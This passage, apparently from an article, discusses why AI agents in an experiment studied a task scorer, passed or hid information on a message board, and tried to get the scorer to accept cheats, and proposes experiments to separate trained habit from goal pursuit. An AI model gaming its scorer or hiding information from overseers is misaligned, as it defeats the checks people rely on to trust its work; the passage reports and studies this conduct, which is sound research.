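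The other possibility is that the behaviour is a trained habit. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the scoring, so it could teach a model to pay close attention to how scoring works. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour. A reader who replied to an investigator's post from the blog Planned Obsolescence offers a simpler account, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information became useful for that. In this account the agents still have an aim, and understanding the scorer is only a means to it.

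The evidence about the agents' motives is also weaker than the evidence about their actions. It comes largely from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

Further experiments in a secure setting could narrow down the explanations. If new agents started the same project without access to the message board, the earlier messages couldn't be the cause, and training would be the likely one. Researchers could also give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. Agents that wanted only to understand it would have nothing left to find out, while agents that wanted a high score would use the description to get one. If the researchers also convinced the agents that nobody would score the work, and they still tried to make the scorer accept their cheats, a wish for a high score wouldn't explain their behaviour either. A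 habit left over from training might explain it, unless the agents also adapted their methods to a scorer unlike any they had met before.
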